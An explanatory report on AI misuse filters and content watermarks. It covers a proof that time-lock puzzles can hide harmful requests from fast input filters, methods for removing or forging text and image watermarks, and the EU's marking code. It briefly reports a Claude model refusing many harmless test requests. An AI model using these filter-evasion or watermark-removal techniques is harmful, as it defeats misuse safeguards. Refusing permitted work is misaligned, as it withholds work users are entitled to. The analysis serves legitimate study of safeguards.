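The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, a problem that its maker can solve quickly and everyone else only slowly. The maker multiplies two large secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a starting number *r*. The puzzle is to calculate

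*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

which means squaring *r* a total of *t* times and keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. Extra processors don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the previous one. But anyone who knows *p* and *q* can first replace the huge exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), which leaves far fewer steps.

If *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, a solver who doesn't know the primes must square ten times. The maker, who knows them, can divide 2^10, or 1,024, by 60 and use the remainder, 4, to get the answer, 2^4 = 16. In a real puzzle, the primes have hundreds of digits and *t* is very large.

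In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's answer as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. Programs that generate text choose their words partly at random, so the attacker can replace the random choices with these digits and get a prompt that reads like any harmless one. Ball and colleagues then construct a model that recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in time, so it cannot distinguish the harmful prompt from a harmless one.

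The result depends on several assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must be as hard as cryptographers believe. The filter must be much faster than the model, let harmless prompts through, and work without seeing the model's internal activity. Harmless prompts must also be varied enough to encode the hidden digits. If the model cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key, the proof also covers filters with at least as much computing time as the model.

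A second theorem concerns output filters. It shows that a filter can fail even if it runs for longer than the model, but only because Ball and colleagues define harm in a way that nobody can recognise without solving a puzzle. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Working ransomware is much easier to recognise than their example of hidden harm, a long business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain kinds of client.

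The theorems show that unfilterable models can exist, but not that Claude or any other commercial model is one. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that contrived weaknesses deserve attention because some have later led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves took more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum through a flaw that people had considered a theoretical curiosity.

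One of the proof's assumptions is realistic, because companies do want filters that use much less compute than the model, and a capable model can decode some disguises that a small classifier can't. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger Claude models decoded more disguised questions, which is a mild, practical example of the gap the proof relies on.

Ball and colleagues' proof also assumes that a filter can't read the protected model's activations, which is no longer true of the best filters. Anthropic's probes do read them, so the proof doesn't apply to these probes, though that doesn't make them secure. If a model had to decode a hidden request before answering it, the decoded request would presumably leave some trace in the activations.

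The theorems also give no failure rates, and they don't distinguish an attack that takes an expert 100 hours from one that takes a minute. No one can guarantee officials that a filter outside the model will stop every attack on every possible model, but officials can ask how much effort a bypass takes, how much it unlocks and how quickly the company repairs it. The severity scale is a first attempt to answer some of those questions.

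### Holding back new models

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause has delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

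This pause is separate from a training delay announced the same day, though some coverage conflated the two. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic also put off training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the training delay.

Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 with a very wide safety margin, which it planned to narrow later, rather than delay the release. With the release pause, it has now chosen to delay instead. A plausible reason is the trade-off in the table of thresholds above. More capable models call for a lower threshold, and at some point the filter blocks so much legitimate work that the product isn't worth releasing without a better classifier.

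Amodei wants the law to require this kind of restraint. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments and testing, and Ortutay quotes a further proposal to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety improves to match. When Anthropic objected to the recall in June, it similarly said that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Until such a law exists, the pause is voluntary. Johnson reports that Amodei also suggested Anthropic would not stand by while competitors overtook it, so the length of the pause may depend on competitors' progress as well as on the classifiers.

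## Marking AI-generated text: SynthID-Text and the limits of text watermarks

Input-output filters can do little about misuse in which each answer is harmless in itself. An essay on the causes of the First World War is a normal request and becomes a problem only when a student hands it in as their own work. The same goes for a fake product review or a thousand similar comments on a proposed law. Watermarks address such misuse by letting someone with the right software tell later that a particular company's model probably wrote the text.

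### Green lists

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Often several tokens would work equally well, and a watermark hides a pattern in the choices among them.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a simple scheme that researchers still use for comparison. Before each new token, the software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It multiplies the probability of every green token by *e*^*δ*, where *δ* sets the strength of the watermark, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

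With *δ* = 2, the multiplier is about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green word's chance rises from 50% to 88%. But if a red word has a 99.9% chance, its chance falls only to 99.3%. The scheme mostly changes the wording where the exact word matters little. A stricter version bans red tokens altogether, which sometimes stops the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

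The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It works out the lists again and counts the green tokens. A person who doesn't know the key will use green tokens at about the rate expected by chance, *γ*, which is the green list's share of the vocabulary. For a text of *T* tokens, of which *g* are green, the detector calculates

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, or how much that number typically varies by chance. A detector that reports a watermark when *z* is above 4 should wrongly flag about 3 human-written texts in 100,000.

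Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and that every word is one token.

| Text | Green words | Green share | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, as the model wrote them | 140 | 70% | 5.7 |
| 200 words, after some rewriting | 120 | 60% | 2.8 |
| 800 words, after the same amount of rewriting | 480 | 60% | 5.7 |

Rewriting replaces some of the model's words with words that are green only half the time. In the second row, this halves the surplus of green words, and *z* falls below the threshold. A detector could lower its threshold to 2.8, but it would then flag about 1 in 400 human-written texts. More text helps because the surplus grows in proportion to length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of length. A watermark half as strong therefore needs four times as much text. More text doesn't help if rewriting brings the green share down to 50%.

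In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' tests, passages of 200 tokens contained an average of 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages at a threshold of 4. The passages it missed were mostly predictable ones, such as those in which the model repeated memorised text. When the team set aside the most predictable quarter of the passages, the detector caught all the rest.

The team also calculated how much of a text someone would have to change to remove the watermark. Changing one token can lower the green count by two, because each token also determines the next token's green list. In the strict version, where every token starts out green, an attacker who knew the lists and changed 200 tokens out of 1,000 in the most damaging way would still leave *z* at 6.3. Removing the watermark from a long text means changing roughly a quarter of the tokens or more, which is tedious by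 hand but easy for another language model.

The false-positive rate is less certain than the formula suggests. If a person repeats "Barack Obama" throughout an article, "Obama" gets the same result every time, which can inflate the count. A detector can avoid this by counting each pair of words only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the *z*-score is an approximation and produces more false positives than expected. It recommends a slightly different way of making the lists that allows an exact test.

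### Tournament sampling

The green-list scheme makes the model favour some words over others that it would otherwise have chosen, which can slightly lower the quality of its writing. SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, avoids this by changing only the source of the randomness. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it chooses each token:

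1. The software combines the last four tokens with a secret key to produce a number called a seed.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a tournament, as if by tossing coins.
3. The software draws candidates at random from the model's own probabilities. Three rounds need eight candidates, and a likely token may appear among them several times.
4. The candidates compete in pairs. The one with the higher score for that round goes through, and the software settles ties at random. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

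The simplest case has one round, two candidates and two equally likely words, "big" and "large". If "big" scores 1 and "large" scores 0, "big" wins unless both candidates are "large", so its chance is 75%. If the scores are reversed, its chance is 25%, and if they are equal, it is 50%. The average over all possible scores is 50%, so over many different contexts the model uses "big" as often as it would without a watermark.

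But the winning word has a score of 1 in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% for a word chosen without the key. The detector averages the scores over the whole text and all the rounds, and checks whether the average is higher than chance would explain. In general, the probability that the winner of the first round has a score of 1 is

½ + ¼(1 − Σ*p*²)

where the *p*s are the probabilities of the possible words, and the part in brackets is the chance that the two candidates differ. If the model is 99.9% sure of one word, the result is 50.05%, and that word carries almost no sign of the watermark.

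Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Actually running them all would take more than a billion candidates per token, but software can calculate each token's probability of winning directly. Each extra round adds evidence, but less than the one before, because the earlier rounds leave less randomness in the choice of token. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) shows that this decline happens in every watermark of this type, and reports that making each round weaker improves both detection and resistance to changes in the text.

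Google tested SynthID-Text on real users by sending a random share of Gemini requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller study, people who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side also found no significant difference in quality. The watermark slowed a small model by 0.57%.

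These results removed the main commercial objection to watermarks, which was that they would lower quality and slow down answers. Google then turned the watermark on for Gemini. But the live test measured only whether users noticed the watermark, so it didn't show whether the watermark would survive attempts to remove it. Google chose the version that preserves quality. A version with more than two candidates in each match makes the watermark easier to detect but distorts the model's writing.

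### Short and predictable text

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes where it fails. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica", which leaves no choice of words in which to hide a signal. Factual passages therefore carry less of the watermark than essays do. Code also carries less, because changing a term often breaks the program, although comments leave more freedom. Short passages of any kind provide too little evidence for detection.

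Text may become harder to watermark as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain about the next word, and that training on human ratings can narrow their choices further. Both effects leave less room for a watermark.

If Claude corrects only the grammar of a person's text, nearly all the words are still the person's, and the watermark will probably be too faint to detect. A heavier edit may leave enough of Claude's words to trigger the detector, and so may a translation, since Claude chooses every word of it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) lists this among the technology's main limitations. A detected watermark shows that Claude was probably involved, but not whether Claude wrote the text or only helped its author. A school that allows students to use AI for translation but not for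 writing essays couldn't enforce its rule with a watermark alone.

### Paraphrase and translation

A watermark in the choice of words disappears when someone replaces the words. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of it in place and a complete rewrite to remove it, but adds that one could then argue about whether the text is still AI-generated. That argument is reasonable if a student rewrote every sentence by hand, but less convincing if the student had a second chatbot without a watermark paraphrase the essay, since no person wrote any of the result. Translating the text with another tool has the same effect.

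Editing can also weaken OpenAI's new watermark, according to the company's own tests, as reported in Southern's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026). Bengio and colleagues concluded in November 2025 that defences against watermark removal and forgery lag behind attackers who adapt.

### The impossibility theorem

Researchers could hope to solve this with a better watermark. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that there is a limit to how much better it can get. They call a watermark "strong" if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without making the text significantly worse. Their theorem states that no strong watermark can exist if two assumptions hold:

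- The attacker can judge quality, meaning that they can tell whether a changed text is still as good an answer to the original request.
- The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and a long enough series of these changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

The attacker doesn't need to know the secret key, or even which watermarking scheme the company uses.

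The proof models the attack as a random walk among all the good answers to a request. The attacker starts from the watermarked answer and makes small random changes, undoing any that lower the quality. After enough changes, the text no longer depends on the starting answer, much as the order of a well-shuffled pack of cards doesn't depend on its order before shuffling. The changes don't depend on the key either, so the final text is unrelated to the key.

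To avoid accusing human writers, the detector must rarely flag text that is unrelated to its key, and this helps the attacker. If the detector's false-positive rate is *ε*, it will flag the attacker's final text with probability about *ε*, so the attack succeeds with probability about 1 − *ε*. The simpler version of the theorem guarantees only half of this, because it assumes the wandering works only among answers of at least median quality. With a false-positive rate of 10%, for example, the guaranteed chance of success is about 45%. A fuller version gets close to 1 − *ε* by extending that assumption to nearly all answers.

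The attack is more powerful than paraphrasing because it doesn't have to preserve the meaning. A student who wants a good grade, for example, can use any essay that would earn the same grade, even if it makes different points from the original.

Both assumptions are plausible for ordinary writing. Judging an answer is usually no harder than writing it, and a language model can do the judging. The second assumption fails when a question has only one acceptable answer, but such an answer can't carry a watermark anyway. The theorem's main practical weakness is that it doesn't establish how many steps the attacker needs. The work grows with the time it takes to remove all trace of the original text, which could be long for a book or a technical report. Judging quality is also harder for a non-expert who needs an expert answer.

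In experiments with three watermarking schemes on 200-token news passages, Zhang and colleagues' method cut the average *z*-scores from 3.5–8.2 to 0.7–1.6, while GPT-4 judged the original texts only slightly better. The schemes didn't include SynthID-Text, which Google published a year later, but the theorem doesn't depend on the scheme. The method also worked on longer texts, whereas detectors could overcome the partial rewriting in the table above if they had more text.

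### Who would bother to remove it?

The usual reply is that removing a watermark still takes effort that most people who misuse a chatbot won't make. Zhang and colleagues accept much of this. They call a watermark "weak" if it survives only certain kinds of change, and they think weak watermarks can still make cheating and misinformation more expensive or inconvenient. Weak watermarks also help developers keep AI-generated text out of training data, since most of it comes from people with no reason to hide its origin.

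How useful a text watermark is depends on who is misusing the model. Suppose 1,000 students hand in chatbot essays, and 900 of them paste in the text unchanged. A detector that catches 98% of intact watermarks will identify 882 of them, even if the other 100 students remove theirs perfectly. But if one organisation posts 1,000 fake comments, it has to set up a removal tool only once, and the detector may then catch none of them. Watermarks are therefore much better suited to widespread casual misuse than to organised campaigns. They could also catch fewer students if a website offered free one-click removal.

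### Forgery and false accusations

An attacker may also want to add a watermark. Someone could write a racist article, give it Claude's watermark and use it as evidence that Anthropic's model produces such text. Researchers call this spoofing. It often begins with stealing, in which an attacker studies a model's answers to learn enough about the hidden pattern to imitate it. Stealing is possible in principle because, for a given key, the same preceding words always push the model towards the same choices. Dathathri and colleagues list both attacks among the limitations of watermarks like theirs.

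An attacker can also make a cruder forgery, without learning the pattern, by taking a watermarked answer and changing a few important words. In the 200-word example above, changing 10 words would leave *z* at about 5, well over the threshold, and 10 words are enough to turn a fair description of someone into a libel. The more editing a watermark can survive, the easier this forgery becomes. A possible remedy is to add a second watermark that breaks when someone alters the text. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) develops such a pair, using the same kind of tournament as SynthID-Text.

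False accusations can also happen without an attacker. Dathathri and colleagues compared detectors at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is common in research but too high for many real uses. If a university checked 1,000 honest essays at that rate, it would wrongly accuse about 10 students. With a *z*-score threshold of 4, it would expect fewer than one false accusation per 30,000 honest essays. Checking for several companies' watermarks increases the risk, because each company's key needs its own detector. If ten detectors each had a false-positive rate of 1% and made independent mistakes, almost 10% of honest essays would trigger at least one.

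One of Google's detectors for SynthID-Text is a model that learns from examples how watermarked and ordinary texts score. *TextSeal* (2026), which proposes a rival watermark, rejects this detector in favour of a *z*-score because the detector's results depend on its training texts. That is a serious drawback in a court or a disciplinary hearing, where the accused may write quite differently from those texts. Dathathri and colleagues propose a partial solution: letting the detector give no verdict when the evidence is weak.

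Anthropic's watermark contains nothing that identifies the user, so a forged one could damage the company's reputation but couldn't by itself show that a particular person had used Claude. Anthropic warns in its help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that a detected watermark is "not fully conclusive". The text may have come from someone else before Claude processed it, or someone may have changed it afterwards.

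### Text that carries no watermark

The easiest way to avoid a watermark is to use a model that doesn't add one. Google's detector can't recognise text from a company that uses a different scheme, or none, or from an open-weight model whose user has left the watermark out. Dathathri and colleagues therefore present watermarks as one method among several. Another is for a company to store every answer its model gives and search the records for a match, but this would mean keeping all its users' conversations. Detectors that look for typical AI phrasing work on unmarked text, but they are less consistent and can wrongly flag text by non-native speakers more often.

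European law has nevertheless expanded watermark coverage quickly. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make AI-generated text detectable by machine. Very short text is exempt, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*.

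Anthropic watermarks text worldwide because it has no reliable way to limit the watermark to Europe. By early December, its list of supported models had 19 entries, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable when a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

OpenAI has moved more cautiously. In October it announced a watermark called textGrain for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, and business customers anywhere who build on its models can choose to turn it on (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). An essay that an American student gets from ChatGPT would therefore normally carry no watermark. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (OpenAI, 2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations".

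### Who can check?

Most people can't test a text for Claude's watermark (Stellman, 2026, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*). Anthropic's detector is in a private preview for regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and some companies. OpenAI is also starting by giving researchers access to its detector.

This caution makes sense because, if anyone could use the detector, an attacker could keep editing a text until the detector no longer flagged it, or keep adjusting a forgery until it did. But a watermark that almost nobody can check is of little use to a reader who wants to know where a suspicious article came from.

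Outsiders also struggle to confirm that a company is using a watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to confirm one in Claude without the key. In the published test he began with, a model is prompted to write a string of digits and a short phrase, then choose one of four words. If the model is watermarked, changing the digits should shift its choice in a consistent way. The test detected the watermark in an open model that Desyatirikov had marked himself. It detected nothing in any of ten versions on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked.

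The watermark could still have been present. SynthID-Text leaves a word unmarked if the few tokens just before it also appeared earlier in the response, which prevents repetitive writing. Desyatirikov showed on the open model that if the software also checks the user's prompt for those tokens, the watermark generally stays active but switches off exactly where the test checks for it. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude works this way.

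Desyatirikov then redesigned the test so that the model had to put the digits together itself, and collected about 13,000 responses from three Claude models. The chance that Fable would choose a particular word now varied by as much as 57 percentage points depending on the digits, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and it refused some strings of digits more often than others. This broke a rule he had set in advance, so he counted the result as inconclusive.

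After Anthropic later added watermarks to the other two models, one of them began to show a shift of the same size and pattern as Fable's, with no refusals, which suggests that the test was detecting the watermark. But in a similar later test, an open model with no watermark varied by 59 points because the digits affected which word it was more likely to choose. A regulator trying to verify a company's watermark would therefore need access to the company's own detector, and preferably to an unmarked copy of the same model for comparison.

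## Marking images and video: a removal contest and Europe's code on combined marks

A picture has far more room for a hidden mark than a paragraph does. A 200-word passage has only about 200 word choices that can carry a watermark, and many of those are forced. A one-megapixel photograph has three million colour values, and most of them can shift slightly without anyone noticing. Image marks can therefore survive much everyday handling, such as compression. But the extra room also helps attackers, who can change just as many values unnoticed.

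### Logos, signed records, hidden marks and logs

A visible mark is a logo or label laid over the picture. Viewers can read it without software, but they can also see where it is. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) consider visible marks ineffective because deep learning can now remove them. Their paper, *SynthID-Image*, describes the hidden mark that Google puts on its AI-generated pictures.

Unlike a watermark, provenance metadata is stored beside the picture in the image file. The main standard, C2PA, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. The software that makes an image calculates a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the image. It puts the hash in a record, along with details such as the program's name, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature and recalculate the hash.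 An outsider without the key can't produce a valid record in the company's name, so false alarms and forgeries should be very rare. But a screenshot copies the picture without the record, and Gowal and colleagues note that metadata often disappears by accident.

A hidden watermark is in the pixels, so a screenshot copies it too. Reading it requires the right detector, which usually only the company that added the mark can provide.

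The maker can also keep its own records, which nobody can remove by editing the file. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes logs, which record each piece of content the system generates, from fingerprints, which are condensed descriptions that can still match the content after someone edits it. Both raise the same privacy problem as storing a chatbot's answers.

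### How pixels carry a message

Google's SynthID-Image adds its mark after the image has been generated, so it works with any generator. One neural network, the encoder, changes the image slightly to embed the mark, and another, the decoder, looks for the mark without needing the original image or the prompt. The mark can also carry a message, such as which model made the image.

Developers of such systems commonly train the two networks together. In simplified form, they try to minimise

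difference(*x*, *E*(*x*, *m*)) + *λ* · error(*m*, *D*(*T*(*E*(*x*, *m*))))

where *x* is the image, *m* the message, *E* the encoder, *D* the decoder and *T* a random distortion, such as compression or cropping. The difference term keeps the mark invisible, the error term keeps the message readable after the distortion, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Gowal and colleagues describe a three-way conflict between image quality, robustness and the length of the message. If the mark didn't have to be invisible, they point out, making it both robust and long would be trivial.

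Many systems detect a mark by counting how many bits of the expected message they can recover from the image. Suppose the message is 100 bits long. An unmarked photograph should match it on about 50 bits by chance, with a standard deviation of 5. A detector that reports a mark at 66 or more matches would wrongly flag about 0.09% of unmarked photographs. A marked image starts at or near 100 matches, so an attacker only has to change about 35 bits to avoid detection.

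A false-positive rate of around 0.1% is standard in research on image marks, but it may be too high for Google's intended use. The company had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, and Gowal and colleagues expect decoders eventually to check most of the content people share online. At a rate of 0.1%, a platform that checked 100 million genuine photographs a day would wrongly flag 100,000 of them.

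### Erasing the Invisible

The largest public test of hidden image marks was a contest at NeurIPS 2024, a major AI conference, in which teams had to remove the marks without spoiling the images. Its organisers, Ding, An and colleagues, say in *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* that 298 teams made 2,722 submissions.

The contest had two tracks of 300 images each. In the "black-box" track, entrants knew nothing about how the organisers had marked the images. In the "beige-box" track, they knew which of two published methods each image carried, but not the settings. Entrants in both tracks had no access to the detector, but they could submit images for scoring up to five times a day in each track.

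An image counted as still marked if the detector found its mark at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which the organisers set using 10,000 unmarked images. A separate score, where lower was better, combined eight measures of how much the image had changed or deteriorated. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for the top three teams in each track.

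| Place | Black-box: marks still detected | Black-box: quality score | Beige-box: marks still detected | Beige-box: quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 0.136 | 3.7% | 0.153 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 0.158 | 5.0% | 0.176 |
| 3 | 8.7% | 0.177 | 12.7% | 0.222 |

The winners, from a university in Abu Dhabi, removed about 96% of the marks in both tracks. On average, the top five teams removed at least 89%. Ding and colleagues judged that the images kept high visual quality, but on a common similarity measure where 1 means identical, the winners' images scored 0.82 for one of the two disclosed methods.

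The team could probably have removed more marks than the winning figure shows. The leaderboard totals fit the formula √(*d*² + *q*²), where *d* is the share of marks still detected and *q* is the quality score. With the winners' beige-box scores, removing every remaining mark would have improved the total only from 0.157 to 0.153. An earlier version of their method left 2.3% of the marks but did more damage to the images, so they gave up some removal for better quality. An attacker who cared less about quality could remove more marks.

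Companies often keep their marking methods secret, but the contest suggests that this gives limited protection. The top three black-box teams left an average of 6.4% of marks in place and the top three beige-box teams left 7.1%, though the comparison is loose because the tracks used different images and marks. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) cites the contest as evidence that attackers who know the method remove more marks, but the leaderboards barely support this. Secrecy may have failed partly because many of the marks left traces that revealed their type. The black-box images without such traces were the hardest to clean and lost the most detail in the process.

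The work took skill. Shamshad and colleagues describe many approaches that left marks in place or ruined the images. But it needed little computing, with under two hours of processor time for the main training step, and anyone can now read which approaches worked.

Invisible marks are vulnerable because, by design, they consist of details a viewer doesn't need. Software that rebuilds a picture can lose those details and keep everything the viewer cares about. The impossibility theorem for text watermarks relies on the same fact.

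### Newer marks

The contest's marks came from academic research, and companies have since deployed stronger ones. Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O, a version of Google's mark that partners can use, with other published marks. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, SynthID-O's detector missed the fewest marked images across a wide range of alterations, and human raters saw the fewest flaws in images carrying its mark. The test covered changes such as compression and cropping, which happen when people share images normally.

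Deliberate attacks are a harder test. *MarkNull* (2026) reports serious vulnerabilities in SynthID-Image, but it tested only 20 images. Even success on all 20 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 86%. Gowal and colleagues at Google consider perfect security impossible and aim to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they can, for instance by limiting how often someone can query the detector.

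*Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) examines five public removal methods and argues that an image stripped of its mark can still show signs of tampering. Those signs could help an investigator who already suspects an image, but they are less useful for routine screening because innocent editing also leaves traces.

### Sora and the platforms

When OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, videos from its Sora app carried a moving visible logo and C2PA metadata, and OpenAI kept an internal search tool that could trace videos back to the app. Within about a week, several websites were offering to remove the logo for anyone who uploaded a video.

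The metadata did little better, even without an attacker. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with its metadata to eight large platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video wasn't real, and it did so in the description. The test used only one video, but it shows how a mark can work as intended and still not inform viewers, because a platform can delete the metadata or not display it.

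OpenAI's search tool didn't depend on the logo or the metadata, so it might still have traced a video after both were removed. But only OpenAI could use the tool, so it was more useful for investigating a video afterwards than for warning viewers.

### Europe's code

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires marks on AI-generated images, audio and video as well as text. The marking technology must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, meaning that different companies' systems work together, "as far as this is technically feasible". The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, explains how to meet these requirements.

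Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duties are binding. Since 2 December they have applied to older systems as well as new ones. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply, while other companies must convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

The code's main technical rule is that images, audio and video need at least two marks: signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The same applies to text in a format that can hold metadata, such as a PDF. Both are needed because no single technique meets all four requirements. Signed metadata can follow an open standard that anyone's software can read, but it is easily lost. A watermark stays with the picture, but each company's watermark needs its own detector. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC, a standards body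 for the news media, notes that it is the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata.

Plain text needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata. One mark is also enough for some closed products, mainly instructive ones, whose output can't leave the device. Logs and fingerprints are optional and aren't enough on their own. An earlier draft would have required them "where necessary", according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

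Companies have to test the marks against two kinds of change:

- Everyday processing includes compression, cropping and screenshots, and also printing a picture and scanning it again, or filming a screen.
- Malicious behaviour includes removing a mark, altering it, and copying it onto other content.

The authorities judge the marks together, so metadata that disappears in a screenshot is acceptable if the watermark survives. But the code sets no minimum success rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies can use their own tests, which the authorities can review. A company could satisfy the code with a mark that does well against cropping but poorly against the methods that won the NeurIPS contest, as long as it can argue that nobody currently does better.

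Under the code, people must be able to check any content that the general public may see, usually free of charge. For plain text, companies can restrict watermark detection to verified experts because the results are less reliable. As with text, attackers can use a public detector to test their attacks. The code encourages companies to limit the number of queries, which should help against attacks that need thousands. A limit wouldn't necessarily stop a skilled team, since the contest's winners succeeded with at most five scored submissions a day in each track, though each submission covered 300 images.

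Platforms are a weak point. An AI provider that signs the code must try to keep existing metadata on any file its system edits, must forbid users to remove metadata, and can't sell tools for removing its marks. But the code only encourages signatories that run platforms or search engines to preserve metadata, so the gap that the Sora test exposed remains open.

Other governments have adopted related rules. Since September 2025, China has required hidden labels in the metadata of AI-generated files and visible labels on content that could mislead the public. California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio. From 2027, it also bars large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data where keeping it is technically feasible.

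### What a second mark adds

Marks combine well because a detector needs only one of them to survive. Suppose ordinary sharing strips the metadata from 70% of copies and destroys the watermark in 5%. If the two losses are independent, only 3.5% of copies lose both marks.

The EU's two marks together protect well against accidental removal, but against a deliberate attacker they are only about as strong as the watermark alone. Deleting metadata takes almost no effort, so someone who can defeat the watermark 96% of the time can defeat both marks 96% of the time.

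A second watermark may fail along with the first if both are of the same type. The winners of the black-box track removed several kinds of mark without knowing what any of them were, so two hidden marks in one image won't necessarily take twice the effort to remove. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* found that adding a new watermark can even erase an existing one, because embedding a mark and removing one are nearly the same mathematical problem. A company that adds a second mark therefore needs to test the two together, and an honest user who edits a marked picture with another company's tool could accidentally damage the original mark.

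Fingerprints are more promising because they fail for a different reason. Someone who removes a watermark usually wants the picture to look the same afterwards, and a fingerprint describes roughly how the picture looks. The better the attacker preserves the picture, the more likely the fingerprint is to match. An attacker could still look for small changes that prevent a match, but would have to do this as well as remove the watermark.

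The disadvantage of fingerprints is that false matches become more common as more fingerprints are stored. If a company compares each new picture with ten billion stored fingerprints, and each comparison has a one-in-a-trillion chance of a false match, about 1% of unrelated pictures will match something. The code leaves fingerprinting optional partly because of difficulties with scale, cost and privacy.

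### More false alarms and more marks to forge

A detector can count either of two watermarks as sufficient evidence or require both. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of removing each watermark and a 10% chance of forging each, each watermark has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and all these events are independent.

| Rule for reporting AI content | Attacker hides AI content | Attacker gets genuine content flagged | False positives without an attacker |
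|---|---|---|---|
| One watermark in use | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Two in use, either is enough | 25% | 19% | 0.2% |
| Two in use, both required | 75% | 1% | 0.0001% |

Accepting either mark as proof that content is AI-generated makes AI content harder to hide, but it also makes genuine content easier to discredit. Someone could copy an AI mark onto a real photograph of a crime so that the people responsible can call it fake. Forgers can choose whichever mark is easiest to copy, so adding a mark that is easy to forge can make the whole system worse. A platform deciding whether to add a small label might accept either mark, but a court asked to reject a photograph should require stronger evidence.

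The code partly deals with this by requiring detection results, where feasible, to show which kind of mark they are based on. A valid signature in the metadata is usually much stronger evidence than a watermark score just over the threshold. But a signature is reliable only if the company keeps its signing key secret, and the code acknowledges that this may be impossible when a system runs on a user's own device.

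False alarms are the easier problem to fix. In the 100-bit example above, raising the threshold from 66 matching bits to 67 roughly halves the false-positive rate, which makes up for adding a second, similar watermark. But fact-checkers must currently upload a picture to each provider's system separately, as IPTC describes. The false alarms then add up as they do for text. With 50 independent detectors, each with a 0.1% false-positive rate, almost 5% of genuine pictures would set off at least one. Bringing the combined rate back to 0.1% would require each detector to use a threshold of 71 matching bits, which would make every mark slightly easier to remove.

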